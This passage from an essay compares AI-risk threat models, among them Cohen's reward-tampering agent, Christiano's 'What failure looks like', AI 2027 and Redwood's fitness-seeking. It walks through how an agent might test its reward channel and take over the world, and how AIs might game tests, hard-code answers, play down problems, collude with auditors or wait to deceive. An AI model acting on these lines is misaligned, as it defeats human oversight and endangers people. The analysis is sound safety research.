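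Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, because the number on the box has always matched the number the camera records. The "distal" hypothesis is that the agent's reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that its reward is the number the camera records. Cohen assumes that an advanced agent would think of both and find them comparably plausible. He accepts that this fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores chess games. The assumption is more likely to hold for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

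Such an agent has a reason to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box reads 0.6, the agent expects 1,000 more rewards, and it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. If that hypothesis is true and the agent can take over the camera, each reward rises from 0.6 to 1, a total gain of 400. The expected gain is 1 per cent of 400, or 4, so a test is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than 4 units of reward to run it. If the agent cared about only the next five rewards, the expected gain would be 0.02, and a test would hardly be worthwhile.

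The test can be as simple as holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 whatever the box shows, which refutes the distal hypothesis. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees and prevent any interference. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, if the agent could. Even after it had blocked every human attempt to stop it, a slightly better defence against comets would still raise its expected reward.

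Until the test, the story resembles CoinRun. Every reward was correct, two goals fitted the data equally well, and the agent pursued the one nobody intended, which supports calling it goal misgeneralization. But when the agent held up the paper, it earned full reward for something nobody wanted. The agent was still learning, so that reward was part of its training data, and under DeepMind's rule one bad reward is enough for specification gaming. The label depends on whether the test counts as the end of training or as part of it.

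Cohen likes neither term. "Specification gaming" suggests that people could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, but the box was already perfect. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent can interfere with that process. He thinks "goal misgeneralization" describes an agent that isn't open-minded enough, such as one that keeps running to the right after the coin has moved. A more advanced agent would try one hypothesis and switch if no reward came. The agent with the camera does this, and its conclusion about its reward is true.

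The usual remedies for the two faults don't work well here either. A better measure of the world would still have to depend on the camera. People could vary the training by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark the reward as invalid, but the agent could then learn that its reward depends on what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Cohen thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and would like someone to study whether this approach is reasonable. He favours changing the agent instead, for example by making it care only about near-term rewards or by having it imitate people.

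The DeepMind review questions an earlier step, the assumption that the agent would aim at reward rather than at something else it had learned to pursue. Cohen replies that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. This argument is persuasive for an agent that must keep working out new tasks from the rewards it receives. It is weaker for a system that stops receiving rewards once people start to use it, and such a system might well have misgeneralized before it could tamper with any camera.

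### "You get what you measure", with and without power-seeking

The classification of part I of *What failure looks like* depends on whether its AIs seek power. DeepMind's team found the text ambiguous and noted that Christiano's later comments suggest that the AIs do seek power. But the team analysed the version without power-seeking, because it differs most from the other models and many people read the story that way. If the AIs did seek power, the cause would still be specification gaming, but the path would change, and part I would share a cell with Cohen and colleagues' model.

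Christiano's comments give some support to both readings. When a reader complained that the story concealed a violent takeover, Christiano answered that in part I "our only problem is specifying goals", and that robot armies would not be a short-term concern there because fairly simple methods could probably keep AIs from killing people. He also agreed that robots would take over soon afterwards, and thought it would by then be too late to prevent this.

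The other classifications differ on whether part I involves AIs that pursue large-scale plans of their own. Clarke and Martin say that all their scenarios do, including part I, and they find takeover by any other kind of AI implausible. The cheat sheet uses part I as the example of a disaster that could happen even without such AIs, because society had failed.

The version without power-seeking has to include a reason why people couldn't correct the systems. A forum commenter gave the example of YouTube, which first had its recommendation algorithm maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback. The commenter concluded that only power-seeking could make the problem permanent, since people may be able to improve AI even if they can't do without it. In Christiano's story, another obstacle is that the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning. But people might use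 AI to help with the repairs, as the DeepMind review suggests. The obstacle would then be permanent only if the AIs that help are faulty in the same way.

Another reader objected that the DeepMind team's scenario assumed too much. The reader argued that training on human approval already rewards answers that deceive people, so a disaster doesn't need an AI that plans its deceptions to gain power, and a scenario with fewer assumptions should be more probable. A member of the team replied that the scenario with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which gives nobody anything to work on, and put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The reader is right that dropping an assumption can't make a scenario less probable, but the broader scenario includes catastrophes both with and without planned deception, so this doesn't show which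 kind is likelier. The 20 to 1 odds are a personal guess about that, and they matter for research because eliciting latent knowledge can help only against deception that the AI knows about.

### What a placement predicts

Clarke and Martin draw the most detailed predictions from their scheme. They treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree and compare the training objective to a window through which the AIs see the world. The window consists of human feedback and measures such as unemployment and approval ratings, and the AIs try to make the view look good. In part I, the window is so wide that an AI can't easily do great harm outside it. The point of no return therefore comes late, and Clarke and Martin think there may be an even chance that the AIs leave some people alone.

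In Christiano's later story, the window is narrower, so training misses more accidents and fails to discourage them. Warning signs are therefore more frequent or more severe. For instance, an automated factory might collude with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. The point of no return also comes sooner, because the AIs need less skill to take control without it showing in the window. In the Production Web, the AIs are trying only to produce more. Warning signs are even worse, the point of no return is earlier, and human extinction is the only likely outcome. In part II, the AIs only have to be able to stop people from taking back control and don't have to keep anything looking good for long, so Clarke and Martin expect the point of no return to come earlier still.

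Most of these differences follow from how far the AIs' goals are from what people want. Only in part II is the fault in a different place, and the AIs there also have the most alien goals. An AI that learned a slightly wrong version of a good objective would be inner misaligned too, but it might leave people as much time as the AIs in part I.

Warning signs also depend on how patient the AIs are. In a comment on the post, a co-author pointed out that the factory and the auditors would never collude if both worked out that someone would eventually notice. They would wait until they were much more capable, so there might be hardly any warning. This could happen as easily with an outer-misaligned AI as with an inner-misaligned one.

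The predictions about competition are less stable. In their first post, Clarke and Martin reasoned that Christiano's later story needs somewhat stronger competitive pressure than part I, or faster progress, to explain why people ignore the extra warnings. In a follow-up, they reasoned that it needs weaker pressure than part I, because people in the story cooperate more in trying to repair the systems. Both arguments are sensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions because a description of the AIs' goals doesn't determine how people would respond.

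Clarke and Martin doubt that where the misalignment sits has any practical effect in the brain-in-a-box scenario. An AI that can overpower everyone will seek influence whether it wants to maximise production, as its designers specified, or wants something it picked up in training. People might find an outer-misaligned AI a little easier to bargain with early on, because they could understand its goal and threaten it. The difference probably wouldn't matter to them after a takeover, but it still matters before training because the two faults need different fixes.

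### Placing newer scenarios

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until a misaligned superintelligence emerges by the end of 2027. The systems belong to a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In Clarke and Martin's terms, the scenario is fast and one company's AI is in front. In the cheat sheet's terms, it belongs with the models in which present trends lead to disaster, and competition between companies and countries is an important social cause.

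Where the fault lies is harder to settle, partly because the scenario's own supporting material leaves it open. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several goals that OpenBrain's Agent-3 system might end up with, and *What goals will AIs have?* describes the same list. The fault would lie in different places depending on the goal.

| Agent-3's goal | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|
| The written specification | The specified goal, if the text has consequences nobody intended |
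| What the developers intended | Nowhere, unless the developers' own goals are bad |
| An unintended version of either | The trained system |
| Reward | Disputed, as with Cohen and colleagues |
| Proxies or generally useful goals | The trained system, if the rewards were right |

The forecast gives arguments for and against a trained system seeking reward. Training most strongly reinforces the strategy of trying to get reinforced, but people and organisations don't usually turn out like that, and drug addicts are perhaps the closest comparison. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do when it obviously wasn't going to get any reward.

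In the scenario's bad ending, the AI no longer follows OpenBrain's written specification. If that document counts as the specified goal, the fault lies in the trained system, as with OpenAI's Model Spec. If the rewards count instead, the specified goal may also be faulty, because the forecast mentions many proxies that would have earned the AI high reward in training, and pursuing some of them may have meant doing things OpenBrain didn't want. The scenario therefore fits best beside Cotra's, under both causes, with power-seeking as the path.

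Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* starts from behaviour that developers already see in current AIs, such as hard-coding the expected answers to test cases, training on test data, and playing down problems in their work. It calls the motive "fitness-seeking", a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and describes ways it might lead to human disempowerment. Reward-seeking is one of these motivations, so the risk model is closely related to Cohen's, but Cohen's agent works out what its reward is, whereas present systems may have little more than habits. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the behaviour to a mixture of motivations that performed well in training, and doesn't regard it as intentional sabotage or evidence of a coherent misaligned goal.

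Fitness-seeking also belongs under both causes, for the same reasons as o3's cheating in METR's tests. Training presumably rewarded some cheating, which then spread to tests that were not used in training.

This places fitness-seeking close to deceptive alignment, but the two should look very different beforehand. A system that seeks a good score on the present task has little reason to delay cheating, so people who check its work more carefully than the grader did should catch it early and often. A system like Hubinger's Pascal would pass the same checks until failing them no longer had consequences for it.
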